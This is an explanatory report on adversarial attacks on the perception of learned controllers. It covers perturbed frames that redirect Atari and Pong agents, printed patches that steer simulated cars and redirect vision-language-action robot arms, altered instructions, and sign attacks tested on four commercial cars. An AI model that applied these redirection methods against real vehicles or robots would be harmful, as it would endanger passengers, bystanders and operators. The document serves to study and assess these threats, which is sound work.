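# Adversarial manipulation of perception in drones, medical systems and self-driving cars, and why it needs its own safety assurance

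## What is a learned controller, and how can its perception be manipulated?

A learned controller chooses actions using a rule trained from data or by trial and error, whereas older machines follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Self-driving cars and autonomous drones are familiar examples. These machines get information about their surroundings only through sensors, so someone who changes the sensor readings can change what the machine does. A perception-level attack deliberately alters what the system senses without changing its software or its trained parameters (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network). Medical software that reads scans has a related weakness, although it usually advises a person rather than acting by itself.

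### From sensor to steering wheel

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on cars, ground robots and drones and finds that all three share one layout, a chain of modules for perception, localization, prediction, planning and control. When a car approaches a pedestrian, its camera delivers an image and its lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses, delivers a cloud of points. A perception model, usually a neural network, turns these into a list of objects, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. Localization estimates where the car is. Prediction extends the pedestrian's movement a few seconds ahead, the planner picks a path and a speed, and the control module converts the plan into commands for the actuators (steering, throttle and brakes). The car moves, the sensors take new readings, and the loop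 starts again.

On a drone, the innermost part of this loop runs very fast. The autopilot program PX4, for example, corrects the aircraft's balance about 400 times a second, according to Zhang and colleagues.

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on cars, notes that each module relies on the correctness of the output before it. If the perception model leaves the pedestrian off its list, the planner won't brake for them, however well it plans. But a false reading does harm only if it gets through the later modules, and a car that combines several sensors into one estimate (sensor fusion) may discard it.

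An end-to-end policy is a single network that takes in sensor data and puts out driving commands. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one that maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. The approach has moved from research into products. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network in the 2024 version of its driving software. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" "overloaded", because many of these systems keep recognizable internal parts and only train them together toward the final driving task.

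In a modular car, an engineer investigating an attack can inspect the list of detected objects and see that a pedestrian is missing. An end-to-end network may have no such list, and a change to the image can affect the steering directly.

### States, observations and rewards

Developers train these policies in two main ways, often one after the other. In imitation learning the network copies recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning it tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a numerical score tells it how well they worked. Much of the research on attacking controllers uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out with examples from the road:

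- The state, s, is the true condition of the world at a given moment, such as the positions of the cars and the color of the traffic light.
- The observation, o, is the information that reaches the agent. It can be incomplete or wrong.
- The action, a, is what the agent does next: turn, accelerate, slow down, carry on.
- The policy, π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In a learned controller it is a neural network.
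- The reward, r, is the score for a step. A car might earn points for getting closer to its destination and lose them for a collision.

The agent does not simply chase the next reward. Training pushes the policy toward the largest expected value of a discounted sum, called the return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a collision ten steps ahead has a reward of −100. It counts as about −90 in the current decision if γ is 0.99, but only about −35 if γ is 0.9. Training with the lower value therefore gives a policy less incentive to brake early.

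After training, the policy usually no longer uses the reward. It maps observations to actions without checking whether those actions would still earn reward. An attacker can therefore leave the reward unchanged and manipulate the observations. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that altering an observation does not change the true state. A pedestrian erased from a car's camera image, for example, is still in the road. The alteration affects what happens next only if it changes the policy's decision. If it does, the vehicle moves to a different position and receives a different observation, so one error can lead to another. The attacker may want the system to perform its own task badly (degradation) or to competently pursue an outcome the attacker has chosen (redirection).

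### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that someone has chosen to make a model produce a wrong or attacker-chosen output. Write x for the input, for instance an image stored as a long list of numbers, f for the model and δ (delta) for the change. Then δ is an adversarial perturbation of size at most ε (epsilon) if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

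The double bars stand for a measure of size, and researchers use several. A common one is the largest change to any single number in the image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this measure, though its version of the definition compares the new output with the correct label. It sets ε to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, so no color value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. People often cannot see a change that small. One ordinary network in the study labeled 94.78% of unaltered test photographs correctly, but 0% under attack within that limit.

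For a controller, the policy replaces f and the observation replaces x. A steering command is continuous, so almost any change to the image will shift it a little, and a shift of a tenth of a degree is usually harmless. The definition must therefore require a change in the action that is large enough, or lasts long enough, to matter on the road or in the air.

The limit ε also fits the physical world badly. It suits laboratory work, where a researcher can add δ to an image number by number. An altered road sign can mislead a camera even when the alteration is obvious to every passer-by, so the change does not have to be small. It does have to keep working as distance, viewing angle and light change. A high success rate measured with ε is therefore little evidence of how well an attack would work on a test track.

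### Why networks have such inputs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the simplest account of why small input changes can fool a model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n input numbers by a weight and adding the results. If every input shifts by at most ε in the direction that raises the score, the score can rise by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. With ε at 8/255 and every weight 0.1 in size, the score moves by nearly 10, while each color value changes by at most about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.2, because most of its effects cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same effect to occur, because designers favor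 nearly linear parts, which are easy to train.

That explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not what the network is responding to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed photographs slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a wrong class, then labeled each photograph with that class. To a person the photographs just looked mislabeled, yet a new network trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labeled test photographs. The perturbations must have carried patterns that predict what is in a picture but that people do not notice, and that a small change can flip. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that such patterns do not explain every adversarial input, because another researcher had built some that do not use them.

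Salvatore and colleagues measured how many independent directions the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat", extends in. They found about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, whereas natural photographs of a class extend in only 10 to 20. A region that big passes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attack better, though this correlation does not show which causes the other.

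Another hypothesis attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This is common in neural networks, and it makes the concepts overlap, so a small change to one disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in synthetic settings that this overlap is enough to create the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of overlap in toy models changed their robustness. In a full-size image network, they tested only the opposite direction, making the network more robust and measuring how the overlap changed. The evidence that overlap causes vulnerability is therefore weakest for full-size networks, where it matters most. Gorton and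 Lewis also note that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

These accounts are fairly compatible. In all of them, the problem comes from what networks learn from data and how they store it, rather than from a coding mistake that a patch could remove.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can reach

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the full model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only observe the model's behavior, for example by sending inputs and reading the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers would have white-box access to a commercial car. Researchers assume it because it shows the worst case, and a defense that works against a white-box attacker should also work against one who knows less.

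Keeping a model secret gives only limited protection, because perturbations often transfer. A change worked out on one network often also fools another that a different team trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks trained for the same task tending to pick up the same hidden patterns. An attacker without access to the target can therefore develop a perturbation on a substitute model. Transfer is not reliable, however, so one of the first things to check before interpreting an experiment's success rate is how much it assumed the attacker knew about the target.

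Access is a separate matter from knowledge, and there are three places where an attacker can interfere.

The first is the data stream, the digital values sent from the sensor to the model. Editing them gives the attacker the finest control, down to single pixels, but requires access to the system or its communications. An attacker with that access may have simpler ways to do damage, so experiments on edited images provide only limited evidence about danger on the street.

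An attacker can also target the sensor itself. Lasers, sound, electromagnetic interference and radio signals, including false satellite-navigation signals, can corrupt a measurement as the device makes it. The attacker needs equipment and usually has to be within range, but does not have to break into anything.

An attacker can also change the scene by placing or altering an object in view of a camera. The camera still records the scene accurately, and the error arises in the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, mainly divides attacks into digital ones, which change pixel values, and physical ones, which change signals in the world. Under that division, sensor and scene attacks are both physical.

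These attacks all take place while a finished system is in use. NIST calls altering inputs at this stage evasion, and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before deployment. A poisoned model may contain a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off later. Poisoning requires the attacker to have different access, and preventing it requires different safeguards, such as control over data suppliers. This report does not cover it. The perception-level attacks described below involve models trained without tampering.

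### Cars, drones and clinics

A self-driving car acts by itself, at speed, on public roads, where strangers can alter the signs, the road surface and roadside objects. The sensors exposed to manipulation vary by design. Waymo's vehicles combine cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's robotaxis, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, rely on cameras alone. In many cars on sale, a driver must still watch the road and take over when something goes wrong, which adds a safeguard if the driver notices in time.

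Like self-driving cars, drones operate in open surroundings, but they cannot pull over. They depend on motion sensors for balance and on satellite signals or cameras for position, so a false reading can send a drone off course even when nothing is in its way. The controller makes hundreds of corrections a second, too many for a person to review.

Unlike cars and drones, most medical systems typically take in a file, such as a scan or a record, that passes through a hospital's network, and they produce a finding or recommendation that a clinician may accept or reject. A stranger on the street can't reach that file, so the likelier attacker has access to the data stream or some influence over what goes into the file. The clinician can catch an absurd result, but a plausible one is harder to catch, and looking at the scan won't reveal a perturbation too small to see. Some medical devices are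 closed-loop, such as insulin pumps that adjust the dose using a glucose sensor, and these are much more similar to cars and drones.

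## How does redirecting an agent differ from making it fail?

An attacker may want a system to fail (degradation) or to competently pursue a different outcome (redirection). Both kinds of attacker can use the same access to the same sensors, but they try to change different scores.

### Two scores

Write o for the true observation and g for the rule by which the attacker alters it. The policy π then receives g(o), and the agent takes the action

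a = π(g(o)).

The attack does not change the agent's policy π, but it uses g to alter observations before π maps them to actions. Together, g and π form a new policy from true observations to actions.

Let r be the reward that the developers used in training, and let r′ be an adversarial reward, a score that expresses the attacker's goal. R(g) and R′(g) are the returns the agent can expect on each score while the attacker applies g. The two goals are then:

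- Degradation: choose g to make R(g) as low as possible.
- Redirection: choose g to make R′(g) as high as possible.

The attacker must usually also keep g(o) within a distance ε of o. The agent never receives r′, which only the attacker uses to plan the attack and the researcher uses to evaluate it.

The obvious way to judge whether a manipulated agent pursues r′ competently is to compare it with an agent trained for r′ from the start. If the manipulated agent collects about as much r′, the redirection is complete. If it collects only a little more than it would have without an attack, the attacker has at best shifted its behavior slightly.

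Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *RAT* that finding the best g for redirecting an agent with a fixed policy is itself an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's actions are the altered observations, and the victim is part of the environment. But even the best g may earn very little r′ if ε is small or if the policy never produces the actions that the attacker's goal requires.

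### A hundred delivery trips

Suppose a self-driving van carries goods from a seaport to a depot. It earns one point for each trip that ends at the depot, and the attacker earns one point for each trip that ends at an address of the attacker's choosing. These numbers are invented:

| 100 trips | Arrive at the depot | Stall on the way | End at the attacker's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 98 | 2 | 0 |
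| Degraded | 40 | 59 | 1 |
| Redirected | 5 | 5 | 90 |

The van's own score falls from 98 to 40 under degradation and to 5 under redirection, so an operator who looks only at that score might mistake redirection for more severe degradation. The attacker's score distinguishes the two. If a cruder attacker disturbed the cameras so badly that 5 trips arrived, 95 stalled and none reached the attacker's address, the van's own score would also be 5, but the attacker's score would be 0 instead of 90.

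Redirection can also leave the van's score unchanged. Suppose the attacker only wants the van to drive past a certain warehouse, and the van does so on 90 trips but still reaches the depot on 98, as many as it did without the attack.

To separate these cases, someone has to record where the vans went and know which destination to look for. One degraded trip also ended at the attacker's address, which will occasionally happen by chance. Evidence of redirection therefore has to include how often the attacker's chosen outcome occurs with no attack and how often it occurs under an untargeted disturbance of similar strength.

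Redirection would also be harder for bystanders to notice. Fifty-nine stalled vans are obvious, but a redirected van keeps its lane and stops at red lights on the way to the wrong address. A fail-safe triggered by signs of malfunction may therefore never activate.

### Making agents lose

The early experiments tried to degrade an agent's performance. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained policies for four Atari games with three reinforcement learning algorithms, then altered every frame as the trained policies played. In many cases the score fell by half or more, even though no pixel changed by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighboring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the change. Such a small change works only for an attacker who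 can edit the pixel values after the image has entered the system.

Huang and colleagues also tried attacks with less knowledge of the target. They prepared the alterations using a different policy for the same game, sometimes one trained with a different algorithm. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but in most games they still lowered the score significantly.

An attacker who wants an agent to fail does not need to interfere all the time. In Pong, a video version of table tennis, a wrong move loses a point when the ball is near the paddle but matters little when the ball is across the screen. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found that altering about 120 frames, picked because a Pong agent was close to scoring, did far more damage than altering frames at regular intervals, about 125 times a game. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017),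 in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that attacking agents in five Atari games at about a quarter of the time steps, on average, reduced their reward as much as attacking at every step.

### Steering toward a chosen state

Lin and colleagues then tried the harder task of steering an agent to a particular state of the game. They let the agent play up to some point, saved the game, and recorded where a random series of actions led from there. They then restored the saved game and attacked the agent's observations to try to steer it to the recorded state. Every target was reachable because a real series of actions had produced it.

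In three of the five games, the agents ended close enough to the target more than 70% of the time when it lay within 40 steps. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the several randomly moving enemies in those games, which made the predictions of future frames that the attack relied on less accurate. An attacker who only wants the agent to lose doesn't need such predictions, but one who wants it to reach a chosen target has to predict both how the agent will respond and how everything else on the screen will move.

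The targets were random, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could cause harm, such as the collision with an obstacle that Lin and colleagues mention as a possible use. They also do not report how often undisturbed agents ended up near the targets, as some presumably would have, since the targets were only a few steps away.

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) gave the attacker its own reward and trained a policy for it. They then altered the frames that another agent saw while it was still learning Pong, so that it would learn the attacker's policy. The attack is therefore closer to poisoning than to manipulating a finished system, and it required no knowledge of the target's network. In a separate check, more than 70% of the perturbations prepared on one network also worked on a second.

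The targeted agent soon fell behind an undisturbed learner and kept losing. However, the attacker's reward in this test was the game score with its sign reversed (R′ = −R), so raising the attacker's reward meant lowering the agent's. The result would therefore look the same whether the attack had redirected the agent or only made it fail. Behzadan and Munir had more specific goals in mind, such as making a drone collide with something on purpose, but a test with a reversed score cannot show whether the attack can achieve them.

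### Eight Pong agents and a different goal

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) ran the missing test in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*. Their motivating example was a vehicle that should carry goods from a seaport to a sorting center but instead delivers them to the attacker's property. The van above is modeled on that example. Their experiment used the game Pong.

A Pong agent normally earns +1 when the ball gets past the opponent and −1 when it gets past the agent. Tretschk and colleagues chose an adversarial reward of 1 each time the ball hits the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent is there to return it. An agent can win without hitting that area, and a ball aimed there may be easy to return, so a high score on one reward does not guarantee a high score on the other.

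Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight trained agents. OpenAI had trained three of them on 200 million frames of play, and the researchers trained the other five on 80 million. For each agent, they prepared a separate network that altered the incoming frames during play while the agent's parameters stayed fixed. For comparison, they trained five more agents from scratch for the center reward. Every agent played for 40,000 frames from each of five random starting points.

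Without an attack, the eight agents trained to win did so comfortably, each collecting more than 100 points on the original score. They also collected about 100 center points, since some winning shots go through the middle. The agents trained only for the center reward collected far more of it but played the ordinary game poorly. Under attack, the eight agents collected about as many center points as the agents trained for that reward.

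The new attack was clearly stronger than an older method on only three of the eight agents tested. For this comparison, Tretschk and colleagues adapted Behzadan and Munir's approach to agents that had already been trained. At each moment, the adapted method looked up what a center-trained agent would do and altered the frame to force that action. This worked 86% to 95% of the time on the five agents they had trained themselves, and those agents collected about as much center reward as under the new attack. On the three OpenAI agents, it worked only 49% to 61% of the time, and the center reward was significantly lower than under the new attack. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that longer training and a different schedule of random moves had made the OpenAI agents harder to manipulate, but they did not test this.

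They list five assumptions, and each of them would be a serious hurdle outside a simulator:

- White-box access. The attacker needs the victim's network while preparing the attack.
- Control of the input stream. The attacker can alter what the agent sees at every step. In the main test the changes were visible, though too slight to bother a human player.
- Enough computing power to train the altering network.
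- The same environment. The attacker prepared the attack in the very simulator in which the victim had learned.
- A fixed victim. If the developers update the policy, the attacker has to start again.

To do this to the delivery van, an attacker would need a copy of its driving network, an accurate simulator of its route, and a way to intercept the camera's images before they reach the network throughout the trip.

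Pong is also an easy setting for redirection. Returning the ball serves both the agent's original goal and the attacker's, so the agent already had most of the skill the attacker wanted. The opponent follows simple rules, and a missed shot loses one point without ending the game. Tretschk and colleagues write in their abstract that the results expose serious threats to drones, medical analysis and self-driving cars, but they tested none of these. Their result shows that a fixed policy can be redirected, but not how often this would be possible elsewhere.

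### From edited frames to an object by the road

*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later relaxed some of these assumptions. Instead of controlling the input stream, the attacker could only put one patterned rectangle in a simulated scene, where it stayed for the whole attack. The attacker still had white-box access to the victim, a policy for a simple car-racing game viewed from above.

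They tried three situations, in which the undisturbed car would go straight, turn left or turn right, and set a target for the car to reach within 25 time steps. The car reached the target location in all three but did not end up facing the right way. On the straight road, the target position was completely off the track, and the real car finished partly off it. Rectangles with random patterns hardly changed the car's path.

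The car's reward is an unreliable guide here too. It fell by about 18% on the straight road and by about 32% in each turn. A random pattern also lowered the reward by about 11% in the right turn, without steering the car toward any particular place. An engineer who saw only a drop of 10% or 20% would have trouble telling which kind of attack had happened, or whether one had happened at all.

The attack depended on the rectangle staying in the car's view. It weakened when the researchers moved the rectangle partly out of view. It also became less accurate when they extended the attack from 25 steps to 30, mainly because the car had driven past the rectangle by then. An attacker who edits the data stream does not need to keep an object in view.

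*RAT*, by Bai and colleagues, gives the attacker a wider choice of goals. They argue that attacks which only lower reward can miss the behavior that matters for safety. For example, if a robot collects coins near a bomb, an attack on its reward keeps it away from the coins but does not make it run into the bomb. In *RAT*, the attacker specifies a goal by comparing pairs of short recordings and marking the preferred one in each pair. In the experiments, a program made these comparisons in place of a person.

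The attacks targeted simulated robot arms, each trained for one job, such as opening a window or locking a door. The attacker altered the numerical readings that the arm acted on, rather than camera images. In eight tests, the attacker tried to make the arm move an object to a place far from the intended one. In another eight, the attacker tried to make it do the opposite of its job, such as closing a window it had learned to open. Success rates ranged from 72.5% to 99%, while random changes to the readings achieved the attacker's goal at most 5.5% of the time.

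Two established attack methods mostly did much worse, even though Bai and colleagues also gave them the exact reward for the new task. One of them beat *RAT* in two of the sixteen tests. The success rates also varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points for the window-closing arm that averaged 72.5%. Still, these tests go well beyond Pong because they involved a physical sequence of movements toward a goal that often contradicted the arm's training.

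### Robots that follow instructions

The newest experiments attack vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple," and produce robot movements. One such model can do many jobs, so the robot may already be able to do what the attacker wants. The attacker then only has to make it act as if it had received a different instruction.

Some of these models write out an intermediate plan before acting on it. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the plan's influence by pairing it with the wrong instruction. One model, GraspVLA, carried out the plan 94.2% of the time and never the instruction. The plan and the instruction influenced another model, MolmoAct, more evenly, and it usually completed neither. Huang, Zhu and colleagues then redirected such robots by placing a printed pattern in the camera's view, without changing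 the user's instruction. They warn that a robot could be made to hand someone a knife instead of an apple.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*. They paired each instruction with a different task chosen by the attacker, and counted a success only if the robot completed the attacker's task. Across five models in a simulated workspace, an existing attack that altered the whole camera image succeeded 46.9% of the time. A version the attacker had refined by watching the robot's behavior under attack succeeded 85.2% of the time, and 75.9% of the time when the objects were in arrangements the attacker had not prepared for. Random noise succeeded at most 0.1% of the time.

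When the attacker could change only a small patch of the image, the refined attack succeeded about half the time, and on one of the five models it did worse than the older attack. In a further test on a model that writes out plans, the *TRAP* attack succeeded 64.0% of the time and the refined version 72.8%.

In a test on a real robot arm, the user asked for a toy bee and the attacker wanted the arm to pick up a watch. The refined patch, printed on paper, succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and the older one in 4 of 15. If the two patches were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four, so these results are weak evidence of which is better. They do show that a printed pattern can sometimes redirect a real arm when the attacker knows the setup in advance.

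These attacks are also fragile, which matters outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues assumed white-box access throughout, and when they tried their patches on a closely related version of the same model, at most 12% of attempts succeeded. Rewording the user's instruction without changing its meaning cut the success rate of the refined patch attack on the plan-writing model from 72.8% to 19.6%. Rewording weakened attacks on the whole image much less, but those attacks require access to the data stream.

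Attackers can also redirect a robot by changing its written instruction. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) made slight changes that left the instruction looking like the original command, and redirected robots more than 90% of the time on seven of nine models. The sensors still capture the scene correctly, so this is not a perception-level attack. But text can also enter through a camera, and written signs have redirected drones, as a later section describes.

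### Why redirection is harder to keep up

To put a bowl on a plate, a robot has to reach for the bowl, grasp it, lift it, carry it, line it up and let go. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker trying to redirect a robot to this task gets it through each of the six stages 90% of the time. If the stages are independent, the attack succeeds 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the time. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail needs to spoil just one stage. With a 30% chance of spoiling each, that attacker succeeds in 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%, of runs. The weaker attack succeeds more often because almost any outcome counts as failure, while only a few achieve the redirecting attacker's goal.

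The stages of a real task are not independent, because each altered action also changes what the camera sees next. Attackers who prepare from recordings of the target task learn which altered images produce the actions they want in the recorded situations, but during the attack the robot drifts into slightly different ones. In a single-scene example from Ye and colleagues, three other attacks reproduced the recorded actions more closely than the team's own attack, but only the team's attack succeeded when the robot actually moved.

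Puthumanaillam and colleagues put a bound on this drift. They compare the attacked robot with an imaginary one whose controller really does pursue the attacker's goal. Let eₖ be the difference between the action that the attacked robot takes at step k and the action that the other controller would have taken in the same situation. After K steps, the distance between the two robots' final states is at most

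L × (αᴷ⁻¹e₀ + αᴷ⁻²e₁ + … + e_{K−1}).

L measures how strongly a change in action moves the robot, and α measures how much an existing gap can grow in one step. If α is 1.1 and there are 20 steps, an error at the first step counts about six times as much as the same error at the last. If α is below 1, early errors fade. The derivation does not depend on what caused the wrong actions, so it applies to altered images as well as altered text. A small total guarantees that the robot ends near the attacker's goal, provided the other controller reaches that goal with some room to spare. The result is only an upper limit, so the robot may still end near the goal when the total is large.

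Redirecting an agent is harder when the attacker can't vary the alteration over time. In the Pong experiment, the alteration was different for every frame, so it could be adapted to what had just happened. A printed pattern stays the same, yet it has to make the robot reach at one point and let go at another. While preparing their attacks, Ye and colleagues found that a change that helped the robot past the stage where it was stuck could spoil a stage that had worked before. Making the robot fail is easier because one pattern that always pushes the arm in the same wrong direction is enough.

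In one respect, the victim's skill helps the attacker. A policy that acts on fresh observations corrects small errors, and if an attack has it heading for the watch, those corrections help it get there. Ye and colleagues saw attacked arms roughly follow the path of the target task, though the details differed. They also note that their method gains little when the robot can't recover from the situations the attack puts it in, so a clumsy robot is hard to redirect even though it is easy to disrupt. This suggests that better and more general robots could be more exposed to redirection, since they have more skills to misuse, but none of these experiments tested this by comparing weaker and stronger versions of the same robot.

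### When stopping is the goal

Some attacks don't fit clearly into either category. Suppose an attacker wants the delivery van to stall and block a road. If r′ is one point per stall, the degraded van in the table earns the attacker 59 points. This counts as redirection under the formal definition because the attack has raised an adversarial reward. The definition also makes degradation a special case of redirection in which r′ = −r, the case Behzadan and Munir tested. But the van doesn't have to drive competently to stall, and the attacker didn't need the sustained control that makes redirection difficult.

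In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied an attack of this sort on robot arms. The attacker picks an action, such as freezing or moving forward, and uses a printed pattern meant to make the robot take that action whenever the pattern is in view. In one test, a real arm putting bread in a basket froze when the researchers inserted the pattern, resumed when they removed it, and froze again when they put it back.

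Han and colleagues' headline success rates, from 79.3% to 100% in simulation, measure how often the robot failed its original task. A robot can fail by freezing or dropping the bread, without doing what the attacker chose. One of the two models also failed 23.5% of the time with no pattern in view, and 39.5% of the time with a harmless one. They therefore also measured the share of steps on which the robot took the attacker's chosen action. This is much better evidence that the attacker was in control, and they report that the share was high.

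Puthumanaillam and colleagues argue that perfect control over one action is not enough to control the outcome. A robot that moves forward at every step is obeying the attacker, but it will not put a bowl on a plate. They count an attack as redirection only if the robot reaches the attacker's goal and fails the original task. This excludes cases where the robot reaches the attacker's goal by chance while doing its original task. It would also exclude a van that an attacker sends past a warehouse but that still delivers its cargo, which is redirection in the ordinary sense. The second condition therefore suits only goals that exclude each other.

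Whether a forced stop counts as failure or redirection depends on how much the attacker decided. If the van could stall anywhere, the attacker has degraded it, even if the result suits the attacker. Making it drive normally for two miles and then halt on a particular railroad crossing is redirection, because the van needs most of its driving skill to get there. Experiments on cars in the CARLA driving simulator, covered in the next section, also treat stopping a car and steering it as separate goals.

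## When does fooling a self-driving car's perception change what the car does?

An attack has component-level success if it fools one model, such as the one that finds road signs. It has system-level success only if it changes what the car does. Most experiments on self-driving cars have measured component-level success. In the smaller number that traced attacks as far as the car's display, steering or brakes, the attacks often had no effect by that point. Attacks meant to make a car stop have worked at the system level more often than attacks meant to hide a sign or steer the car.

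### Early tests on signs and lanes

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition in drive-by tests. The researchers worked for Harman, a supplier of car electronics, and had no access to the car's sign-recognition software. They prepared the signs using their own models and at first expected fewer than 5% to work on a different system. Some researchers in the 2010s had thought that attacks through physical objects would never work on a road, because a small change in size or viewing angle was often enough to cancel the effect of an alteration. The tests covered only one car, and they measured which signs it recognized, not how it drove.

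*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes how Sato and colleagues used an altered road surface to make an automated lane-centering system leave its lane before a driver would have time to react. It also cites a study led by Ningfei Wang, in which attacks that made a model miss an object more than 70% of the time could still have no effect when researchers ran the complete driving system, with its tracking, planning and control. Wang then studied cars on sale.

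### Four cars on a parking garage

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks could hide road signs from the car systems that recognize signs and display them to the driver. They borrowed or rented four cars with such systems from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States.

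The black-box attack used three methods that had already transferred between research models. The testers re-created these methods with advice from the original researchers and prepared each one on two substitute models. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognized both, so there were five sign functions and 30 combinations of method, substitute model and function. The testers ran each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

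The altered sign had an effect in 2 of the 30 combinations, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models. Both successes involved the stop-sign function of a single car, where two of the six set-ups hid the sign in all three runs. The same car recognized the speed-limit sign every time.

A method's success rate on research models was a poor predictor of its effect on the cars. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations. A method with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes on the cars.

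An attack that worked half the time would still fail three times in a row about one time in eight, so zero successes in three runs is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. Twenty-eight such results make it hard to believe that the attacks work on commercial cars in general. The number of cars this finding covers is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate that it applies to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted every car the brands sold, which assumes that all of a brand's models share one system.

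### Why a fake sign should be easier than a hidden one

The team suspected that memory was part of the explanation. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one camera frame to the next, typically keeps a missing object for less than three seconds. Those three cars apparently store a sign with its location and clear it only after passing that spot.

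Such a memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. Suppose the car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack works at each of them with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed every time, because one correct detection is enough for the car to remember it. To plant a fake sign, the attacker has to succeed only once. If the detection moments are independent, the chances are:

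- Hidden sign: pⁿ
- Fake sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.9 and n at 20, hiding succeeds about 12% of the time and faking almost always. The gap depends on how long the sign is in view, and therefore on speed. A car covers 50 meters in about 22 seconds at 5 mph but in about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If it needs a full second to register a sign, it has roughly 20 chances at the lower speed and 3 at the higher one:

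| Attack's chance at each moment | Detection moments | Sign stays hidden | Fake sign registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10% | 20 | nearly 0% | 88% |

The rooftop tests may understate how well the hiding attacks would work at normal speeds. Driving at 5 mph was a sensible precaution, but it gave the cars far longer to spot each sign than they would have on a street.

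Treating an attack's success at each moment as independent is a simplification, because the sticker on the sign stays the same, the light hardly changes, and an attack that works at one distance will probably still work a meter closer. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, hiding a sign and faking one would both work 90% of the time in the top two rows. Real cases lie somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

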